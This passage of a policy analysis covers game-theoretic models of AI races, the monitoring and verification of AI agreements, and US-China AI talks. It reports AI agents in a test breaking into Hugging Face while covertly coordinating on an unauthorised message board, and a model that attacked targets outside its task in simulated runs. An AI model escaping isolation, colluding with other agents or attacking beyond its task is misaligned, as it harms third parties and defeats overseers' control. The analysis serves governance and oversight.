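In the cases so far, each developer immediately sees what the other is doing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider developers that keep new systems inside the company for a time *L* before deploying them. A developer that breaks a pacing arrangement can race unseen for that long. When the rival finds out, it also starts racing, but the developer that cheated keeps its lead of *L*(1 − *g*).

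With the numbers above, the value of cheating depends on the lag:

- no lag: 1 / (2 + *h*), the same as joint racing, because the rival joins in at once
- endless lag: 1 / (1.5 + *h*), because the rival never finds out
- a lag of *L*: 1 / (1.5 + *h*) − [1 / (1.5 + *h*) − 1 / (2 + *h*)] × e^(−(1.5 + *h*)*L*)

Pacing holds as long as cheating is worth no more than 0.40. At a hazard of 0.9, the value of cheating rises from 0.345 with no lag towards 0.417 with an endless one, and it passes 0.40 at a lag of about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, it starts at 0.385 and passes 0.40 at a lag of about 0.09. On the ten-year scale, pacing would hold if cheating stayed secret for about six years in the first case, but for less than a year in the second. These lags were calculated from the paper's formula, and the paper gives only the general rule.

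Below the lower danger threshold, pacing fails however short the lag. Above the upper threshold, pacing can survive any lag, because racing is not worth the danger even if nobody notices. Between the two, pacing can survive only if the lag is short enough. Monitoring therefore matters most when the danger is serious enough to make both sides want a deal but not serious enough to stop them from cheating on it.

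A long lag also changes which game the developers are in. At a hazard of 0.6, both prefer joint pacing to joint racing. If each can see what the other is doing, they are in an assurance game, where each will pace if it is confident the other will too. If the lag is longer than 0.09, each would race even if it were certain the other would pace, as in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Shortening the lag can restore the assurance game, but it does not guarantee restraint, because joint racing remains a stable outcome at every lag.

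Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research. Whether a similar arrangement could work between states depends on what inspectors and intelligence agencies can see. The model probably understates the need for such access because it assumes that undeployed systems are harmless, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test.

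*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two papers, is less favourable to monitoring. In its model, a company that stops cannot restart, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If news travels very slowly, there are outcomes in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. If it travels fast, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second. Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust by letting each company suspect that its rival is of a kind that will never stop. If trust is low, every outcome ends in disaster. If it is moderate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both stable.

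At moderate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can do harm. Suppose two companies are ready to stop today without waiting for proof. If news of a stop starts to arrive sooner, each may decide to keep going until it sees the other stop, and then neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough. The paper derives this result in a simplified setting where a company would always prefer to stop if its rival did.

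### When does knowing a rival's position raise the danger?

Monitoring may reveal how advanced a rival is as well as whether it is keeping a promise, and these two kinds of information have different effects. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that knowing how advanced rivals are can increase the risk of disaster. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster.

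A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. At µ = 2, the range of possible capability is twice as large as the most a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for three sample cases:

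| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, because a team then cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only spoil a victory it would have had anyway. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so a dangerous winner emerges only when all the teams are weak. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. With two teams, a narrow gap between them is more likely than both being weak, so full knowledge is the most dangerous condition in the first row. In the second row, where enmity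 is lower and cutting corners matters more than ability, it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply a similar model to states and drop one of its strongest assumptions, that the highest score always wins. The chance that state *i* beats state *j* depends on their scores *k* and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness:

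P(*i* wins) = e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ))

If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss and there is no reason to cut corners on safety. If *m* is very large, the smallest advantage decides the winner. At *m* = 6, a state that is level with its rival and gives up a tenth of the maximum level of safety raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 per cent. In an illustration with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities ranging up to 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and less dangerous when *m* is below 6.

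In their model, public knowledge leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut corners if they discover they are close. They illustrate the second effect with Sputnik. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet launch of October 1957 revealed the Soviet Union's progress, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and avoided setting off a race with its rivals, although it had built six weapons by 1990.

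The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of not knowing how far a rival has progressed. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases show that beliefs about a rival affect how fast a state moves. They are weaker evidence about safety, because Emery-Xu and colleagues do not show that the American missile or satellite programmes became more accident-prone as they sped up.

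Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In a 2023 manuscript of the same paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager describe how estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, when American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb, and they put far more money into building one. AI may follow a similar course if developers become confident that a given amount of computing power will produce a given advance.

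These results concern knowledge of a rival's position, while the finding that pacing needs prompt detection concerns knowledge of its conduct, so the two are compatible. In *Racing to the Precipice* and the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states learn each other's positions and then choose their safety levels once, so they cannot reward each other for restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, developers watch each other's conduct and can respond to it. A government should therefore be more willing to prove that it is keeping to an agreed speed than to publish how far it has got, especially in a close race. Proving its speed without revealing its position is hard in practice, because an inspector who can measure progress usually learns the position too.

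### Can a state pause out of self-interest?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause or race. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. The harm from that disaster, *C*, is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. When the winner's advantage is as high as possible, a safe loss is worth 0.

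For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these minimum values of *C*:

| Technological uncertainty | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.2 |

At the lower uncertainty, a state will join a mutual pause if it thinks losing control is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It will pause alone only if it thinks losing control is nearly nine times as bad. Between those values, the states are in what the paper calls a world of trust, which resembles the assurance game.

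If one state is ahead, the two may want different things. Suppose uncertainty is 0.1 and the leader's advantage gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause. Under the formulas, the leader pauses even against a racing rival once *C* is above about 1.4, but the laggard joins a mutual pause only when *C* is above about 3.6. If both put *C* at 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome the paper calls subversion. This would be a serious problem for the United States, because pausing on the strength of its lead would also give the laggard its best chance to overtake.

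The paper's uncertainty measure shows how much luck affects which of the two states wins. The paper describes it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but one state always wins in this model. The measure is the inverse of decisiveness, and in both papers states race harder when a small advantage is more likely to win. Neither paper includes the possibility that superintelligence is impossible.

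Two other assumptions favour a moratorium: that a pause removes all risk of disaster, and that a state that pauses can still win the race. "Pause" here therefore means developing with the greatest care, not stopping. The 15 per cent figure is the paper's own estimate, drawn from surveys in which researchers gave widely varying answers. The paper's evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control is also mixed, because it includes President Biden's executive order, which has been rescinded.

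### What the models leave out

None of these models properly covers the case of lasting advantage. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, profits rise smoothly with a lead, and no lead is large enough for one side to stop the other. The threat of racing later can therefore deter cheating now, but it might not if one burst of progress brought a decisive advantage. *Racing to the Precipice* has a winner who takes everything, but its teams choose only once, so they cannot build cooperation over time.

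The loss from a disaster is also limited in the worked example, where the worst that can happen is that profits stop. A government that otherwise put the hazard at 0.3 would prefer joint pacing only if it saw more than an 8 per cent chance that racing would make disaster immediate and certain. A government that also counted its citizens' lives would prefer pacing at a lower probability. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier if developers take account of harm to society as well as to themselves.

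Rivals may also disagree about the hazard. Suppose Washington estimates it at 0.9 and Beijing at 0.3. Beijing then expects at least 0.435 from racing, whatever Washington does, and only 0.40 from joint pacing, so it races. An agreement to pace would need both governments to put the hazard above the lower threshold, so the less worried government could block it.

In the model, the speed of safety work is fixed in advance, but in reality governments can pay for more of it. Its speed may also depend on progress in AI, if researchers need advanced systems to study or to help them. A pause would then slow safety work too, so waiting would achieve less. The maximum speed of development is also fixed in the model. If AI sped up research, a party that cheated could gain far more during the same lag.

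Assuming only two players is another simplification. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical number of companies, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dividing the same resources among more companies also shifts effort from safety to speed. In the 2023 manuscript, Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the danger grows further if losers can cause disasters too, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care and so invests less in safety. In their formula for states that do not know their own capabilities, this lowers the safety level by up to 45 per cent when enmity is 0.9 and responsibility for safety is equal.

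States can also bargain in ways that these models leave out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing in some circumstances, but when technological leadership is very valuable, whether it is self-enforcing depends on the size of the gap between the rivals.

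The players in these models calculate their interests correctly, but real people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference.

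Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Both findings came from exploring the data after the original predictions had failed, and the players risked only their own winnings, not a shared disaster. If governments behave the same way, seeing a rival speed up will push them toward racing more than new evidence of danger will hold them back.

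## What can monitoring show, and to whom?

If restraint depends on how soon a rival would notice cheating, it matters how much governments can see. They monitor AI to learn what their own developers are doing, to judge how far a rival has got, and to check whether another state is keeping an agreement. Information that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another. Beijing learns nothing from a company's report to a Californian agency, and a spy may tell Washington about a secret Chinese project without supplying evidence that Washington can show to others.

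### What governments know about their own developers

Frontier developers face different rules in different places, and not all of the rules put information in a government's hands.

| Rules | What the developer discloses | Who receives it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents on request, and serious incidents "without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office | In force. Since August 2026 the Commission can also test models and impose fines |
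| California's SB 53 | A safety plan, and critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | The public gets the plan, and the state's emergency services office gets the incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety plan, and safety incidents within 72 hours | The public gets the plan, and state officials get the incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
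| White House accord | The findings of internal teams and outside auditors | A committee of the company's own board | Voluntary, with the first deadline on 31 December 2026 |

Europe's monitoring powers are the strongest, because officials can test a model themselves instead of relying on what its developer writes about it. But these powers apply to models put on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. Chatham House, a London think tank, also argues that regulators mostly lack the computing power to evaluate frontier models independently and cannot hire enough technical staff to match the companies.

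California's law goes further by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It doesn't require an outside audit, so officials rely on the developers' own assessments.

President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promised four layers of oversight: controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify how to test a model. Its text allows that the measures could later become law, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence'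 safety accord with tech CEOs*.

On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before there are any standards to apply. The auditors will report to each company's board, not to the government.

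Officials can learn more by testing models before release. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for this, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the company's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, by tampering with software that they relied on. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 per cent, The Next Web reported in September 2026. An outsider could not have run this test on the public version, because only OpenAI could switch off the filters. A government that relies on voluntary access loses this information if the company stops cooperating.

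### How long did the Hugging Face attack take to come to light?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how slowly information can reach a government even when the developer is in its own country. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, give this sequence:

- **11–13 July:** OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during their hacking test.
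- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.
- **26 August:** METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The victim knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had not worked this out before 20 July, so a government could not have learned it earlier through any reporting law. The scale of the agents' cooperation became public five weeks later.

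Reporting deadlines start when the company discovers an incident. If California's 15-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August, 24 days after the attack began. New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July, 12 days after the attack began. It is unclear whether California's limit applied. California's law treats loss of control over a model as reportable only if it causes death or injury. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A government that wants early warnings would need a definition of reportable incidents that includes break-ins that injure no one.

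A government could also try to shorten the time before discovery. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who could read the agents' logs in July might have noticed thousands of messages between systems that were supposed to be isolated. This is far from certain, since OpenAI's own staff took a week after the attack ended to connect it with their test. Embedded evaluators would help a government only if they had the right or the duty to tell it what they found.

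### Judging a rival from outside

A government has no such rights over a rival's companies, but it can test the models they release. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. It used 19 sets of tests, some public and some developed privately. The American models did better overall. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best of them solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their working material.

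Anyone can download DeepSeek's published models, so such tests do not need permission from the company or the Chinese government. But they cover only the models a company has chosen to release, so they cannot reveal a stronger model that DeepSeek keeps for its own research or one that the Chinese military has developed in secret. A company can also stop publishing, and it would have the most reason to do so when its models became strategically important.

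Chips and data centres are harder to hide than models. Satellite pictures show roughly how large a data centre is, and other sources may indicate what equipment it contains. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led by Oxford researchers, explains that this tells a government less about AI than it did about missiles, because a missile silo has one use, whereas the same chips can train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or do scientific calculations. These uses look the same in a satellite picture.

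Spies and hackers may fill in some of the detail. Harack and colleagues warn that their access can disappear when the rival improves its security, and that a government that discovers a violation may be unable to say so without exposing its source. Intelligence can help a government decide how fast to develop AI, but it is much less useful for supporting an agreement, because other states cannot check it and the accused state can deny it.

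### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no system for verifying compliance. Harack and colleagues give two reasons. The great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten them, partly because they had nuclear weapons. Verification would also have meant collecting information on civilian biotechnology, including trade secrets, because offensive and defensive work are hard to tell apart. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992.

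States agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 without solving verification, but they spent decades solving it for chemical weapons before agreeing to a ban. Civilian and military work overlap in AI as they do in biology, where the overlap made weapons hard to inspect for. But a government that expects AI to bring great power will worry more about cheating than the 1972 signatories did.

Many agreements on AI would be easier to check than a limit on its development. Harack and colleagues rate several kinds:

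| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

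A deal to pace frontier development would count as regulating data centres, and nobody could verify compliance with that kind of agreement in 2025. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit belongs in the last row of the table. The improvement in verification over five years also depends on political will, and Harack and colleagues expect AI computing to remain largely unverifiable without it.

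### What would inspectors have to establish?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, break the task into four claims. They are concerned with large-scale work, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months, because smaller projects would be very intrusive to police. To be confident that a state is complying, inspectors need to confirm that:

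1. its developers trained and ran their models in the way they declared;
2. those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the agreed rules;
3. the declared data centres are not doing other large-scale work on the side;
4. there are no large undeclared data centres.

A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation of any of the first three claims but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre. The chance of catching a well-informed cheat is about 30 per cent, and improving the first three checks won't raise it. A second, independent way of finding hidden data centres, with a 50 per cent chance of success, would raise that chance to 65 per cent. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend several independent layers of verification. They identify six: security features in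 the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

### Counting chips

AI needs specialised chips, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print them, and TSMC of Taiwan dominates their manufacture. Inspectors could therefore start at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes combining a chain of custody, in which each company documents every transfer along the supply chain, with monitoring of chip factories and audits of their stock. These measures are meant to reveal undeclared production and chips that have gone missing between the factory and a declared data centre.

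The more chips inspectors account for, the less room there is for secret work, but they can rule it out by counting alone only if they account for nearly all of them. If a country had a million AI chips and inspectors traced 95 per cent, 50,000 would still be missing. If 5,000 were enough for a banned project, inspectors would have to trace more than 99.5 per cent.

Chip accounting would miss a secret factory and old chips for which nobody kept records. The best gaming chips are another gap, since they are nearly as capable as some specialised ones. Chip accounting can still start early. Harack and colleagues suggest that states begin tracking chips and chipmaking equipment now, alone or in small groups, and widen the effort as politics allows. Starting now would leave fewer untraced chips to argue about later.

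### Inspecting sites

Inspectors and cameras at a declared data centre can confirm that the chips are where the state says they are, and that nobody removes them. This is the most familiar form of verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency increasingly supplements its nuclear inspections with round-the-clock surveillance, and on-site inspectors helped verify compliance with the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles.

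An inspector can't tell what chips are computing by looking at them. A 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require owners to switch off chips whenever inspectors can't be sure they aren't being used for banned training. Inspectors or approved devices would then keep checking that the chips stay off, which needs little new technology. But chips that are off can't do permitted work either, so a government would probably accept this rule only if it thought the danger was very great.

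On-site inspection also doesn't work for undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues list satellite images, financial audits and information from data-centre suppliers as ways to find hidden sites. These methods work best for finding a single large site. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will be able to train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, there might be no large site to find.

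### Checking what a cluster is computing

The remaining problem is to tell permitted work from forbidden work on running chips. One idea is to measure the chips' power use, which has a recognisable rhythm during training because they alternate between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests how far an inspector could trust that rhythm by applying three detection rules to 200 five-minute power traces for each of several kinds of work. Five of these kinds were not training, including a decoy that imitated training's power pattern without producing a model. Every rule classed all five as training in at least 97 per cent of traces.

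The rules also missed some real training. When chips trained a model without synchronising, two of the rules detected it in only 59 and 47 per cent of traces, although the third detected it every time. An inspector who relied on power readings alone could accuse an innocent state or clear a guilty one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current supplied to a chip, including during training hidden inside work declared as serving customers. Its measurements come from a single type of chip, the NVIDIA H200, whereas a real data centre may contain several types, and its operator may want to deceive the inspectors.

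Devices on a data centre's network could provide stronger evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway between a group of chips and the outside world, which would record what goes in and out for inspectors to check later. The design is still schematic, and it would fail if the operator had another connection to the chips, such as a hidden cable, so someone would also have to inspect the building. Harack and colleagues think developers could design, build and install devices of this kind in as little as several months of focused work, but they leave open how much it would cost and how long it would take to equip every large data centre.

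Another approach uses the chips themselves. Some leading AI chips already have "confidential computing", a security feature that can prove which program a chip is running without revealing the data. This could cover part of the world's AI computing fairly soon. Adding new features would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign their chips and customers would have to replace the old ones. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China and the United States would each have to take readings from the other's chips partly on faith.

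A developer might try to avoid these checks by splitting a banned training run into many small jobs. Harack and colleagues say random checks would be enough to catch this. If inspectors examined 1 per cent of small jobs, a run split into 1,000 pieces would have less than a one in 20,000 chance of escaping examination entirely. If they examined 0.1 per cent, the chance would be about 37 per cent. An examination would catch the run only if inspectors recognised the job as part of it, which is much harder than selecting the job.

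### What people inside could reveal

Monitoring through whistleblowers and interviews requires no new technology. Training a frontier model takes many people, and any of them might report a violation. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the most readily available but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A state that meant to cheat could restrict a banned project to trusted employees and keep everyone else away from the inspectors. Whistleblowers would also need protection from their own government, and that protection would be hardest to provide where the government had ordered the violation.

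As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project may need fewer people, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers. Technical checks are also getting harder, because chips are becoming more powerful and algorithms more efficient, so a cheat needs less equipment each year to reach a given level of ability. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification can keep a particular capability out of reach forever. They see its role as overseeing the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

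### Would inspection expose secrets?

The information that would prove compliance is often what a state or company most wants to hide. A developer's model weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, are worth stealing, and military data centres may contain plans and intelligence. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept any agreement that gives a third party access to confidential model weights and training processes.

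Harack and colleagues propose a way to test a model without showing it to the other side. It relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters computed from a piece of data. The string does not reveal the data, but if the owner produces the data later, it proves that nothing has changed. The procedure would work roughly like this:

1. While a data centre trains or runs a model, its chips or network devices produce commitments to the code, the data and the model.
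2. The other state receives the commitments, which tell it nothing about their contents.
3. The developer sends the real data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states have helped to build and secure.
4. The neutral centre confirms that the data match the commitments and runs the agreed tests.
5. Only the results come out, for example that the model stayed within a limit on training.

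This answers part of the objection, because no foreign official would see the weights. But both governments would still have to trust that the other's hackers could not break into the neutral centre. A centre holding the secrets of every leading developer would be one of the most valuable intelligence targets in the world. Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies verification would need, and expect cheats to be able to get around the technical layers until there has been substantial progress.

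Locations are sensitive too, because an enemy could bomb or hack a data centre it learned about through inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Even before there is a treaty, governments can make future inspections less intrusive by keeping AI data centres away from secret military equipment.

### What monitoring is worth in each stakes case

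If AI is an ordinary technology, governments mainly need to watch their own developers. Incident reports and audits would help them deal with accidents, as they do in other industries, and they could learn enough about foreign competitors by testing released models. Protecting a modest advantage would hardly justify opening secret data centres to a rival's inspectors.

If a lead brings lasting power, information about a rival becomes far more valuable and harder to get, because a state that expected to win would have strong reason to hide its progress. Speed of detection would matter most. If research were running ten times faster, 30 days of unnoticed cheating would yield 300 days' worth of progress. An agreement would then need checks that worked within days, and none of the technical methods can yet provide them. A government that takes this possibility seriously has good reason to fund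 the development of these methods, but it cannot yet rely on them for its security.

Verification is most likely to work if haste endangers everyone. A state would then gain less by cheating, so imperfect checks could be enough to make an agreement hold, and each side would have a reason to show the other that it was complying. Each would also care how the other supervised its own companies. China and the United States would each want the other's developers to discover and report an escape like the one in July within hours.

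## What can talks between rivals achieve?

If a government wants to hear within hours that an AI system has escaped in a rival country, it depends on the rival to tell it. The two governments therefore have to agree beforehand on when and how to give such warnings. Warnings are one of four things that talks on AI can produce, and some of the others are much harder to obtain.

| Product of talks | Example | What it requires |
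|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding of a danger | Scientists from both countries agree that AI systems can deceive their testers | Experts who are free to speak candidly |
| Warning of incidents | One government tells the other that an AI agent has escaped | A government that finds out in time, agreement on what is worth reporting, and someone to take the message |
| Rules of conduct | Warships do not aim their guns at each other | Breaches that the other side can see for itself |
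| Binding limits | A cap on the computing power used to train a model | Verification, a penalty for cheating, and governments that can control their own companies |

China and the United States have agreed no binding limits on AI and are unlikely to do so soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two governments' agreements so far belong mostly in the first two rows of the table.

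### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi did agree on one commitment, affirming in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Washington gave up little, because the US nuclear policy review of 2022 had already made a similar promise. The statement did not cover software that warns of an attack or advises a president on how to respond, so a human could still base the final decision on a software error.

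The US and China discussed AI again in New York on 20 September 2026, during trade talks led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Including AI in the trade talks puts senior officials in charge of the discussions and makes them part of a regular series of meetings. But a tariff dispute could interrupt them, and trade officials would not be the ones who had to trace an escaped AI agent.

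Xi then visited Washington, where he and Trump agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) gives the White House's wording, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) gives the Chinese foreign ministry's.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
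| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The two accounts differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept using "AI". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House did not define an incident and that it was unclear what notice each side would have to give.

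The governments have different hopes for the dialogue. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed three directions for the November round in an article that Wallstreetcn republished as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: a common way to grade AI risks, a bigger say for other countries, and rules on which incidents to report, how fast, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which would rule out much of a role for other countries. The two sides are closer on risks. Bessent told CNBC in September that he hoped to agree on the main ones, including out-of-control AI agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

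In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Such exchanges could help each side understand the danger better, but they would not limit what either country builds.

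The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit is closer to a rule of conduct, but it is vague. In the interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and later that they should be involved in launching any "major military operation". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

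A rule this loose would be easy to keep without changing much. If an AI system proposed 200 targets in an hour and one officer spent 18 seconds approving each, a human would have taken part in every decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. Outsiders also could not check compliance, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program launched it.

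On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails" on AI, although in September he had been reluctant to add any. He did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place or what it had produced. There was also no public sign that the incident channel was working. According to UDN, the two sides had originally agreed to meet by the end of the year, so a delay would not necessarily mean the process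 had collapsed.

### What would an incident channel need?

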